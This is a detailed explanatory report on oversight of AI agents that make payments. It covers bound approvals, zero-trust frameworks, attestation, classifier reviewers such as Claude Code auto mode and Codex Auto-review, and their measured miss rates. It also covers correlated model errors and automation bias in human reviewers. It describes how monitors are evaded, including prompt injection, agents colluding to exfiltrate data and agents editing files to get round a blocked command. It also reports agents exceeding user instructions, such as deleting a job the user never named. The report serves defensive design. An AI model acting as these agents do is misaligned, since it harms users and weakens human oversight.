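The company has to decide which terms the signature covers. If it covers every field, correcting a spelling mistake in the payment note requires a new approval, and reviewers get needless requests. If it leaves out the currency, an agent could turn an approved 48,000 dollars into 48,000 pounds. Tsipursky would require a new decision after a material change to the supplier, the destination, the total value or the payment instructions.

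Software should make the comparison because people may approve without making it. Gervais reports that, for this reason, NIST no longer accepts login prompts that ask users to compare two codes and then approve.

Gervais also suggests testing an approval step by trying to misuse it. The company approves a payment, then tries to send the money to a different account, use the approval after it expires, use it twice or present it to another service. The pipeline should reject every attempt. The log should also distinguish payments that a person has just approved from those made under a standing rule, such as one for fixed monthly rent. Both may be legitimate, but recording both as "human-approved" would mislead an auditor about how many payments people had examined.

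Gervais runs a technology company and Tsipursky runs a consultancy, and both articles are opinion pieces without test results. The EU rule gives their proposal more weight, although a bank customer usually knows whether she owes her landlord €500, while a reviewer may not know whether the company owes its supplier $48,000. Binding the approval ensures the company sends the payment the reviewer confirmed, but Gervais accepts that no such process can prove the reviewer understood the payment or decided wisely.

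### What the approval screen should show

A bound approval gives little protection if the reviewer saw a misleading summary. Suppose the model's summary reads "Routine payment to our packaging supplier, matches the order", but the proposal contains a different supplier's number. The reviewer relies on the summary, but the signature covers the proposal, so every later check confirms that the company sent what the reviewer signed.

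The screen should therefore take its details from the same record that the payment software will execute. Gervais would still let the agent explain its recommendation, but any change the agent makes to the destination or permissions between approval and execution should trigger a new decision. For the $48,000 invoice, the screen could show the supplier's name, the account number, the date the account last changed, the amount, and the matching order and delivery receipt. The model's explanation could appear separately, labeled as written by a model. Tsipursky would also give the reviewer a visible way to refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to someone else.

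Attackers may also alter what the reviewer sees on the screen. A signature does not prove that the application displayed accurate information before the reviewer signed. A draft web standard called Secure Payment Confirmation addresses this for online shopping. The browser displays the payment details, and the bank or other party relying on the approval checks that the signed details match the transaction it expects. Gervais notes that the draft considers a merchant who gives one amount to the bank and another to the browser.

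### Anthropic's zero-trust framework

On 27 May, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a published framework that applies these ideas to agents in general (*Zero Trust for AI agents*, 2026). The framework has three tiers of controls, for organisations with different levels of experience and risk tolerance, and an eight-phase process for introducing them. The process includes limiting each agent's access, isolating it from other systems, checking its inputs and outputs, and protecting its memory. Anthropic sells agents, and the announcement also promotes its security product, so the framework is advice from a company with a commercial interest and not evidence that the controls work.

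Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), by a company that sells access-control software, explains how permissions differ between the tiers. In the lowest tier, an agent has a fixed role, and the system refuses anything the role does not allow. In the middle tier, the system also checks circumstances such as the time and the sensitivity of the data. Only the highest tier requires a new decision for every action. An organisation could therefore follow the lower tiers and authorise an agent only once per session. An agent hijacked at 10:05 could then keep the permission it received at 10:00. The Five Eyes agencies' advice to make a fresh decision for every request suits payments better.

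A company that buys an agent should also ask what its supplier means by the tier names. The tiers are Foundation, Advanced and Optimized in Anthropic's announcement, but Pomerium calls them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, so a supplier that claims to meet "Advanced" could mean the middle tier or the highest.

The framework is stricter about credentials. According to Pomerium, it no longer allows permanent access keys even in the lowest tier, and agents should use short-lived passes with narrow permissions. IDSA's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* describes a stronger version in which a separate service creates the credential and inserts it directly into the connection. The agent never holds the credential, so a prompt injection cannot make the agent reveal it.

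Anthropic also proposes a test for choosing controls. *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, jc-aiwiki's notes on the guide, explains that a control should make an attack impossible, not just tedious, because an AI attacker can keep trying at almost no cost. A limit of ten payments an hour fails this test, while payment software with no function for paying unlisted accounts passes. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a critical review, questions whether repeated attempts cost so little, since attackers also have to pay for the models they use. The test is also too strict for payments, because a daily limit of $250,000 caps the loss even though an attack remains possible.

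In *Anthropic AI Security Framework is a Start but Fails to Deliver*, Rosenquist calls the framework a good start but unrealistic as a comprehensive plan. He argues that it applies methods designed for slower and more predictable systems. This criticism is stronger for an agent that can run any command on a computer than for one that pays invoices, since companies had rules for payments long before they had agents. OpenAI also recommends limiting an agent's access to what its task requires and enforcing those limits before harm occurs.

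### Attestation

Even when every action is checked, an auditor must still prove that the approved software ran and that nobody altered its output. Attestation addresses this by letting an outsider check signed evidence about the computer system.

In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes a system for public agencies that use a model to help score grant applications. The model runs in a protected area of a processor that even the computer's operator cannot read. The processor produces a signed report containing a hash of the software and settings in that area. An auditor checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the approved version, and confirms that the report is not a copy of an old one. For each application, the system also signs a record that links the original document, the cleaned text given to the model, the model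 and scoring rules, and the result.

In the invoice pipeline, such a record could show that the approved model read this invoice and proposed $48,000, and that nobody changed the figure afterwards, but not that the company owed that amount. Bicakci makes the same distinction. Relying on this evidence also requires trusting the processor's maker.

Li and colleagues designed AEGIS for scientific supercomputers. It attests what an agent does rather than which software is running. Before the agent starts, AEGIS signs a profile of its permitted behaviour and ties the profile to that job, so an attacker cannot substitute a looser profile. Every second, a monitor on each machine sends a signed summary of the agent's actions to a central verifier, which checks it against the profile.

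The verifier also checks for cooperation between agents. In one attack, an agent copies sensitive data to a shared folder and another agent sends it out. Each action may look harmless alone, so AEGIS raises an alert when one agent writes to a location and another reads from it soon afterwards. For the most serious violations, AEGIS ends the job and cancels the agent's credentials.

Li and colleagues ran each of their four attacks three times on a real machine, and AEGIS detected the attack in all 12 runs. Detection took about half a second, because the attacks began halfway through the one-second reporting interval. They ran the wider comparisons in simulation. On the same four attacks, a filter for outgoing data, a file audit and a strict sandbox each detected two, and software that analysed each agent separately detected none.

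The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers tried only 42 harmless actions. If those actions were a random sample of normal work, a true false-alarm rate of almost 7% would still be consistent with the result. In another test, removing any one of four specialised checks let the matching attack through, and a basic policy that covered only file locations detected none of the attacks. This shows how much AEGIS depends on foresight, so the results provide little evidence about how it would handle an attack that nobody anticipated.

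AEGIS also acts after the first harmful step. In the tests on the real machine, 50 to 519 bytes typically left before detection. That is a tiny part of a scientific dataset, but even 50 bytes can hold a bank account number and an amount. Shortening the interval to a tenth of a second cut detection time to about 50 milliseconds, which is still too late to stop a payment that has already gone out. Li and colleagues accept that some resources may need stronger checks before the action.

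### The cost of writing rules

The main practical objection to output checks is that somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Even a rule like "the invoice must match the order" has to account for partial deliveries, added fuel charges and refunds for damaged stock. The rules also need updating as the company's suppliers, limits and staff change. A badly set rule can block legitimate payments or let bad ones through. Li and colleagues call this reliance on written rules the primary limitation of their system, AEGIS, because it cannot detect a violation of a limit that nobody put in the profile.

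The cost of checking outputs with rules depends mostly on how many kinds of action the agent can take, and much less on how many outputs it produces. Suppose an analyst who costs $75 an hour spends 40 hours writing and testing a rule and two hours a month maintaining it. The rule costs $4,800 in its first year, whether the company receives 1,000 or 10,000 invoices a day. Human review at $8 per invoice would cost $8,000 a day even at the lower volume. But an assistant with 300 kinds of action, each needing one such rule, would cost $1.44 million in the first year, and many of those rules might never prevent a loss.

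A company needs fewer rules if it gives the agent narrower tools. OWASP gives the example of an application that needs to write a file. If the developer lets the model run any system command, the rules have to cover everything a system command can do. A tool that only writes files needs rules about the file's name, location and size. Many payment rules already exist, because accounting systems match invoices with orders and enforce spending limits for human staff.

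The rules do not have to cover every case either. If the software holds anything that no rule allows, a missing rule takes up some of a clerk's time but does not lose the company $48,000. The company can start with rules for ordinary invoices, send partial deliveries to a clerk, and write a rule for them only if they are common enough to justify it.

Software can help write the rules. AEGIS lets users write a profile by hand, start from a template or have a language model draft one from a description of the task, but Li and colleagues still want a person to review the result when security matters most. The company can also test a draft rule on last year's invoices to see how many honest payments it would have stopped and whether it would have caught the known errors. A second model could judge some cases that are hard to write rules for, but its answers would also need checking.

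Maintaining the rules also creates a security risk. Staff have a reason to loosen a rule whenever it stops a legitimate payment, and an attacker who raises the approval threshold from $20,000 to $200,000 no longer has to deceive a reviewer about the $48,000 invoice. Pomerium reports that Anthropic wants organisations to review, sign and record changes to an agent's settings as strictly as changes to software code. It makes sense to treat payment rules the same way, and to stop anyone who proposes a looser rule from approving it.

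The objection remains strong for general-purpose agents, which may take actions that nobody listed in advance. A company without the resources to write rules for such an agent can let it read and draft freely but require a person to approve any action that moves money, deletes a record or sends something outside the company. This takes less work than writing 300 rules only if such actions are rare enough for reviewers to handle.

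## The case for using a second model as reviewer

A general-purpose agent can produce too many outputs for people to read, and too many kinds of output for written rules to cover. A second model can review all of them without fatigue. It can also compare a proposed action with what someone asked for, which fixed rules often cannot do.

In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user of its programming agent, Claude Code, wrote "cancel my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A rule that lets users delete jobs would have allowed this. A second model that has read the request can detect that the user never named that job and that it may belong to somebody else.

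A model reviewer could also cost less. Under the review formula, an $8 human review of a $500 payment is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 3.3%. If a model did the same review for five cents, with the same catch rate and the same 5% of correct payments wrongly stopped, the threshold would fall to 0.7%. Most of the remaining cost would come from wrongful stops, at $40 each. If the model wrongly stopped only 0.4% of correct payments, the threshold would be 0.07%, and the company could afford to review almost every payment. People would handle only the few payments that the model stopped.

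### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code used to ask its users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention to them. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. An action goes through up to three steps:

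1. Fixed rules allow actions that only read data, along with specific commands that the user has approved in advance.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without review, because programmers can inspect and undo them later.
3. The classifier reviews the rest, including system commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier first gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it blocks, a second stage reasons through the same material and may release the action. More than twenty default rules describe actions to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, disabling logs or sending internal data to outsiders.

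The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations, so the agent cannot persuade the classifier with claims such as "the user implicitly approved it earlier". It also removes the text that the agent read from files, websites and tools, so a hidden instruction in a web page cannot reach the classifier directly. When Anthropic restored this material, the classifier did worse on a test of agents exceeding their instructions. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

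Withholding text also removes evidence. If the agent names a job the user did not mention, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up. A payment reviewer built this way would receive the clerk's request and the proposed payment but not the invoice, so it could not check the $48,000. The company could give it the purchase order and delivery receipt instead.

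When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code also denies an action if the classifier returns no verdict. Letting the agent try again makes sense for programming, but a payment company should send a blocked payment straight to a clerk, for the same reason that it limits attempts at the format check.

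### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI has built a similar reviewer for Codex, its programming agent. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how a separate agent reviews requests to go beyond those limits. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and asked the user about the other three, so people handled three requests instead of 720.

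The table compares the two systems as their developers document them.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Those that fixed rules do not settle, except most edits inside the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| What the reviewer receives | User's messages, standing project instructions, the agent's commands | User's messages, the agent's visible messages, its commands and their results |
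| What it does not receive | The agent's messages and the results of its commands | The agent's hidden reasoning |
| Verdicts | Allow, or block with a reason | Approve, or deny with a reason |
| When a person is involved | After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | When the agent finds no safer route; the system also halts the task after three denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

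The Codex reviewer receives the results of earlier commands, so it can check where a job name came from, but it can also be exposed to hostile text in those results. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer can also look up missing facts with read-only tools, though it rarely does. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse it again.

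### Published error rates

Anthropic tested its classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test | Actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's instructions, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless interruptions but more than doubles the misses. A company with some human reviewers might prefer the first stage alone. At the same rates, the first stage would stop about 85 of 1,000 correct invoices a day, which is within the 96 that two reviewers can check.

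The 17% miss rate is imprecise because the test included only 52 actions. About nine were missed, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test also included only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so it left out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, which did not authorise it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls auto mode a large improvement on having no checks, but "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

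An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), produced much worse results. It used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. These led to 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones, partly because 36.8% of the actions were edits to project files, which the classifier does not review. When the agent could not run the usual command, it often edited a file to get the same effect. Even among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

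Ji and colleagues chose hard cases on purpose and do not think their results contradict Anthropic's. Still, the gap means a buyer cannot assume a published miss rate will hold for its own work.

Anthropic later published new tests in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In one, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. This comparison somewhat overstates the classifier's advantage, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user.

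The testers would have added little to the classifier. Of the 116 commands it missed, they refused only six. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

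Trajectory Labs, another company that Anthropic commissioned, tested 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode, but this is weak evidence for the classifier because only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, since attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

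In OpenAI's own tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run hostile code or send data out. The second figure falls to 90.2% if it includes attempts to delete or tamper with data, although Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not serious.

### When both models make the same mistake

Suppose the invoice company's model proposes 10 wrong payments a day, or 200 in 20 working days. If a second model misses 10% of them, 20 go through. If it misses 60% because it makes the same mistakes as the first model, 120 go through. A supplier that tested the second model on errors its staff invented could honestly advertise the 10% rate, even though the model could miss 60% of the company's actual errors.

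Models do share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

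Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A stronger reviewer may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them with the model it reviews. Choosing a reviewer from a different company does not reliably prevent shared errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

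The researchers also used some models to grade other models' answers. A grading model accepted a wrong answer if it would have given the same answer, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

The 60% that Kim and colleagues measured covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the share of all errors that a reviewer would miss. Suppose the reviewer works out each payment independently and blocks any that differs from the first model's proposal. If it also errs on 100 of the 200 wrong payments, and 60% of those errors match the first model's, it misses 60 of the 200, or 30%.

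Adding more reviewers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth depends on the number of models, k, and the average correlation between their errors, φ:

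k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent voters would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was about as accurate as its best single member, and on two other datasets it was less accurate. People also disagreed on many of the items, so the figures may not apply to a question with a definite answer, such as whether a delivery arrived.

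*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten models, whose combined votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two models that differed only in their random training seed, and 0.24 on average between different models. A reviewer model from another developer can therefore reduce shared errors but is unlikely to eliminate them. This supports the Five Eyes agencies' advice to add human approval when several agents agree on a high-stakes action.

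Giving the reviewer different evidence may catch more errors than using a different model. If two models read the same forged invoice, both may accept the fraudster's account number. A reviewer given the supplier's record instead can notice that the account numbers differ. The company should also collect real errors from its own model through random audits and measure how often the reviewer misses them.

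### Zero trust and the second model

A more basic objection under zero trust is that a verdict of "approve" is itself a model output. If the payment software acts on it without another check, the company has trusted a model after all. Adding a third model to check the second would leave the same problem. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and do not expect such systems to offer firm guarantees.

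In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) gives an example of an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. The instructions for a piece of outside software include a command for the agent to download model files before running a test. The download tool is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach, but the command looks like an ordinary part of the task. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands, wants independent confirmation of the prompt injection results, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

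Defenders reply that the second model is only one layer among several. Anthropic's configuration guide calls the classifier "a second gate". An organisation's fixed prohibitions apply first, and the classifier cannot override them. OpenAI's Auto-review likewise does not widen the sandbox. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI also blocks unwanted network destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

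Fixed rules and models can cover some of each other's gaps. Anthropic's guide shows how to require a person's approval for any command that begins with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository. If the agent puts an option between "git" and "push", the rule no longer matches, but a model can still recognise what the command does. Conversely, when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, its classifier may lose a user's instruction not to send code, but a fixed rule against sending code stays in force.

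The most dependable layers remove an action altogether. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy head of information security, advises companies that fear an agent will delete their main database to remove the delete function from the agent's tools. He also describes an agent for handling technical incidents that Anthropic moved to a newer model in November 2025 without changing its tools or permissions. The agent then, for the first time, asked another agent to write a fix for the fault it had found. The fix still had to wait for a person's review, because that limit did not depend on what anyone expected the model to do.

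The reply is convincing only if the company keeps the other layers. Suppose fixed rules stop 150 of the 200 wrong payments. A reviewer that misses 60% of the errors it sees would stop 20 of the remaining 50, leaving 30. Without the rules, the same reviewer would leave 120. The second model therefore belongs after the business rules and before human approval in the invoice pipeline. If it blocks a payment, a clerk takes over. If it allows one, the payment only moves to the next step, and anything above $20,000 still needs a person's approval. An attacker who fully controlled the second model's verdicts could delay legitimate payments but could not approve one that the other controls would have stopped.

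## Whether reviewers notice wrong outputs: the experiments

Any argument for human review depends on what share of wrong outputs reviewers catch, and a company may assume 60% when the true figure is 20% or 90%. Researchers measure this by showing people AI recommendations, some deliberately wrong, and recording how often people accept the wrong ones. Many of the best experiments involve doctors, partly because experts can determine the correct answer to a medical test case in advance.

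### What it means for review to work

The claim that human review works may mean that a person with a model does better than the person alone, that the pair does better than the model alone, or that the person stops the model's worst errors. The same experiment can support one of these and not another.

Suppose a clerk working alone would decide 100 of 1,000 invoices wrongly, and the model alone would decide 40 wrongly. The clerk then reviews the model's outputs, stops 10 of its 40 errors and rejects 35 correct payments. Together they get 65 invoices wrong, which is better than the clerk alone and worse than the model alone.

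The company might still want this review. If one of the 10 stopped errors was a $48,000 payment to a fraudster, the company avoided that loss by spending $8,000 on the clerk's time and $1,400 on wrongful stops, at $40 each. If all 10 were small duplicates, the company wasted most of that money. Accuracy is the same in both cases because it weights every mistake equally.

### Automation bias and complacency

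The standard definitions of complacency and automation bias come from research on automation that is much older than language models. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on both problems, which researchers had usually studied separately. Complacency arises when people do several things at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. For example, a clerk who is also answering calls from suppliers may stop opening the attachments.

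Automation bias leads to two kinds of error when a decision aid is imperfect. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong recommendation, such as a proposal to pay $84,000 on a $48,000 invoice. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem because the aid did not flag it, such as a second bill for the same delivery.

Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and that this bias affects teams as well as individuals. If they are right, the EU AI Act's requirement that human overseers remain aware of automation bias will achieve little by itself, and a second human reviewer may repeat the first one's mistake.

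Language models could make the bias worse because their output is fluent and sounds confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### The prevalence effect

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, because they give up each search sooner. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

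The effect matters more as models improve, because better models make fewer errors. Suppose invoice reviewers behaved like those volunteers. If a model got 500 of 1,000 invoices wrong, they would catch 465 errors and miss 35. If a better model got 10 wrong, they would catch seven and miss three. The company would still be much better off with the better model, but its reviewers would read about 140 invoices for each error they caught, compared with about two with the worse model. A better model therefore weakens the case for review by lowering two terms in the review formula, the chance of an error and the catch rate.

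Finding a tool in a picture differs from comparing an invoice with an order, so the figures may not carry over. In the medical experiments, researchers often make between a third and a half of the AI's advice wrong so that they can collect enough errors to study. If the effect does carry over, reviewers may catch a larger share of the errors in these experiments than they would at work.

### Radiologists shown wrong ratings

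In the best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

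| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also much more likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. Such an error is more likely to lead to unnecessary tests than to a missed cancer, so the table does not show how many of the most dangerous errors the radiologists failed to catch.

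The figures are not exact catch rates either. A radiologist who rejected the suggestion but chose another wrong category had noticed something, yet the table counts that as a failure. The radiologists also never rated the same mammograms without a suggestion, so some of the 12 may have been hard for them anyway. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI system did not exist. The experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI.

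A company could accidentally reproduce these conditions if it closely supervises a new invoice model for its first month and the model makes no mistakes. Its reviewers would then have the same reason to trust the model as the radiologists did.

### Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

A language model gives reasons for its advice, so a reviewer has more to argue with than when given a rating on a scale. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of such advice, run in the summer of 2025. The 44 participants, all physicians registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the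 other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group with unchanged advice and 73.3% in the group with the errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The group with the errors also had a lower share of cases in which the physician's leading diagnosis was correct, by an adjusted 18.3 points.

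These averages cover all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only on those three, the average score on them was about 28 points lower than the comparison group's. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. However, the comparison group received good advice rather than none, so part of the gap comes from help that the other group didn't get, and only the rest is harm from being misled.

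*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. In the experiment, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw answers from an assistant built on Llama-4 Scout, along with the sources it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

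Regrouping the published counts by whether the assistant was right gives something close to a catch rate.

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right (644 decisions) | 577 | 67 |
| Assistant wrong (92 decisions) | 31 | 61 |

The physicians finished with the right answer 34% of the time when the assistant was wrong, and with a wrong answer 10% of the time when it was right. If invoice reviewers performed like this, an $8 review of a $5,000 payment would be worthwhile only above an error rate of about 0.7%, twice the threshold for a reviewer who catches 60% of errors. Reviewers in an approval step might do somewhat better, because they can correctly reject an output without knowing the right answer.

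Automation bias explains only 17 of the 61 failures, in which the physician had the right answer and gave it up for the assistant's wrong one. In the other 44, the physician was already wrong before seeing the assistant's answer. More vigilance would not have helped in those cases, because the physician lacked the knowledge to recognise the error. An organisation with a low catch rate therefore needs to find out whether its reviewers trust the AI too much or know too little, because the remedies differ.

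Physicians gave up correct answers far more often when the assistant's citations seemed to support a wrong one. When the assistant was wrong and the physician thought none of its sources supported its answer, the physician kept a correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer, the physician kept the correct one in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. Physicians who were already persuaded by the answer may also have read the sources more generously. The pattern is still worrying for the invoice company, because a forged delivery receipt from a fraudster can make a wrong recommendation look well supported.

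Wrong advice was fairly common in both of these experiments. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of a real system that was seldom wrong. Pathologists reviewed lung tissue with and without the system, whose prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Accuracy fell after AI help in 32 observations, and the researchers classed 12 of these as strict harm from adopting an erroneous prediction. That is one such case for every ten wrong predictions, far better than Dratsch's results would suggest. The pathologists might have been wrong about some of the other cases on their own, so this does not mean they caught 90% of the system's errors. Still, the trial gives a reason not to apply the failure rates from Dratsch's simulated system to every tool.

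### People and models, together and apart

The broadest evidence on average accuracy comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It expresses the differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations, so tasks with different scoring can be compared.

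People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. The loss was slightly larger, 0.27, in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a reviewer does when approving or rejecting a payment.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The pair beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a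 task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

All those experiments predate today's models, but trials with language models have mostly shown the same pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with a language model scored a median of 76% and those without one scored 74%, not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

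According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians using GPT-4 scored higher than unaided physicians in a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, though they took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues also found that AI help had a benefit over conventional resources. Physicians working with AI did not automatically outperform the model alone in either trial. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* likewise reports that in earlier research on matching faces, people with AI help never surpassed the AI's own accuracy.

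The dermatology experiment also fits this pattern. Physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with the assistant. The assistant's answers were right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%).

As models improve, they will outperform their reviewers at more tasks, and average accuracy will become a weaker argument for review. A company could then defend human approval only on other grounds, such as that the reviewer may have information the model lacks or may catch the few errors that do the most harm. The experiments provide little evidence about those errors, because most of them count serious and trivial mistakes equally.

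The limited evidence gives some cause for concern. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check independently. It also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made participants less accurate than they were without AI. Reviewers may therefore be least likely to stop an expensive error when it is also hard to check, as a careful fraud usually is.

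### Explanations and feedback

According to RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, Dratsch suggested several remedies in 2023: showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reaches its outputs, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. Researchers have since tested some of these ideas, along with others.

Explanations have not reliably helped reviewers, and they can persuade a reviewer of a wrong answer as well as a right one. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also describes a study in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnosis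 on the screen, even though the explanations contained errors.

Explanations may help reviewers who also learn how their cases turned out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 papers included a condition with feedback.

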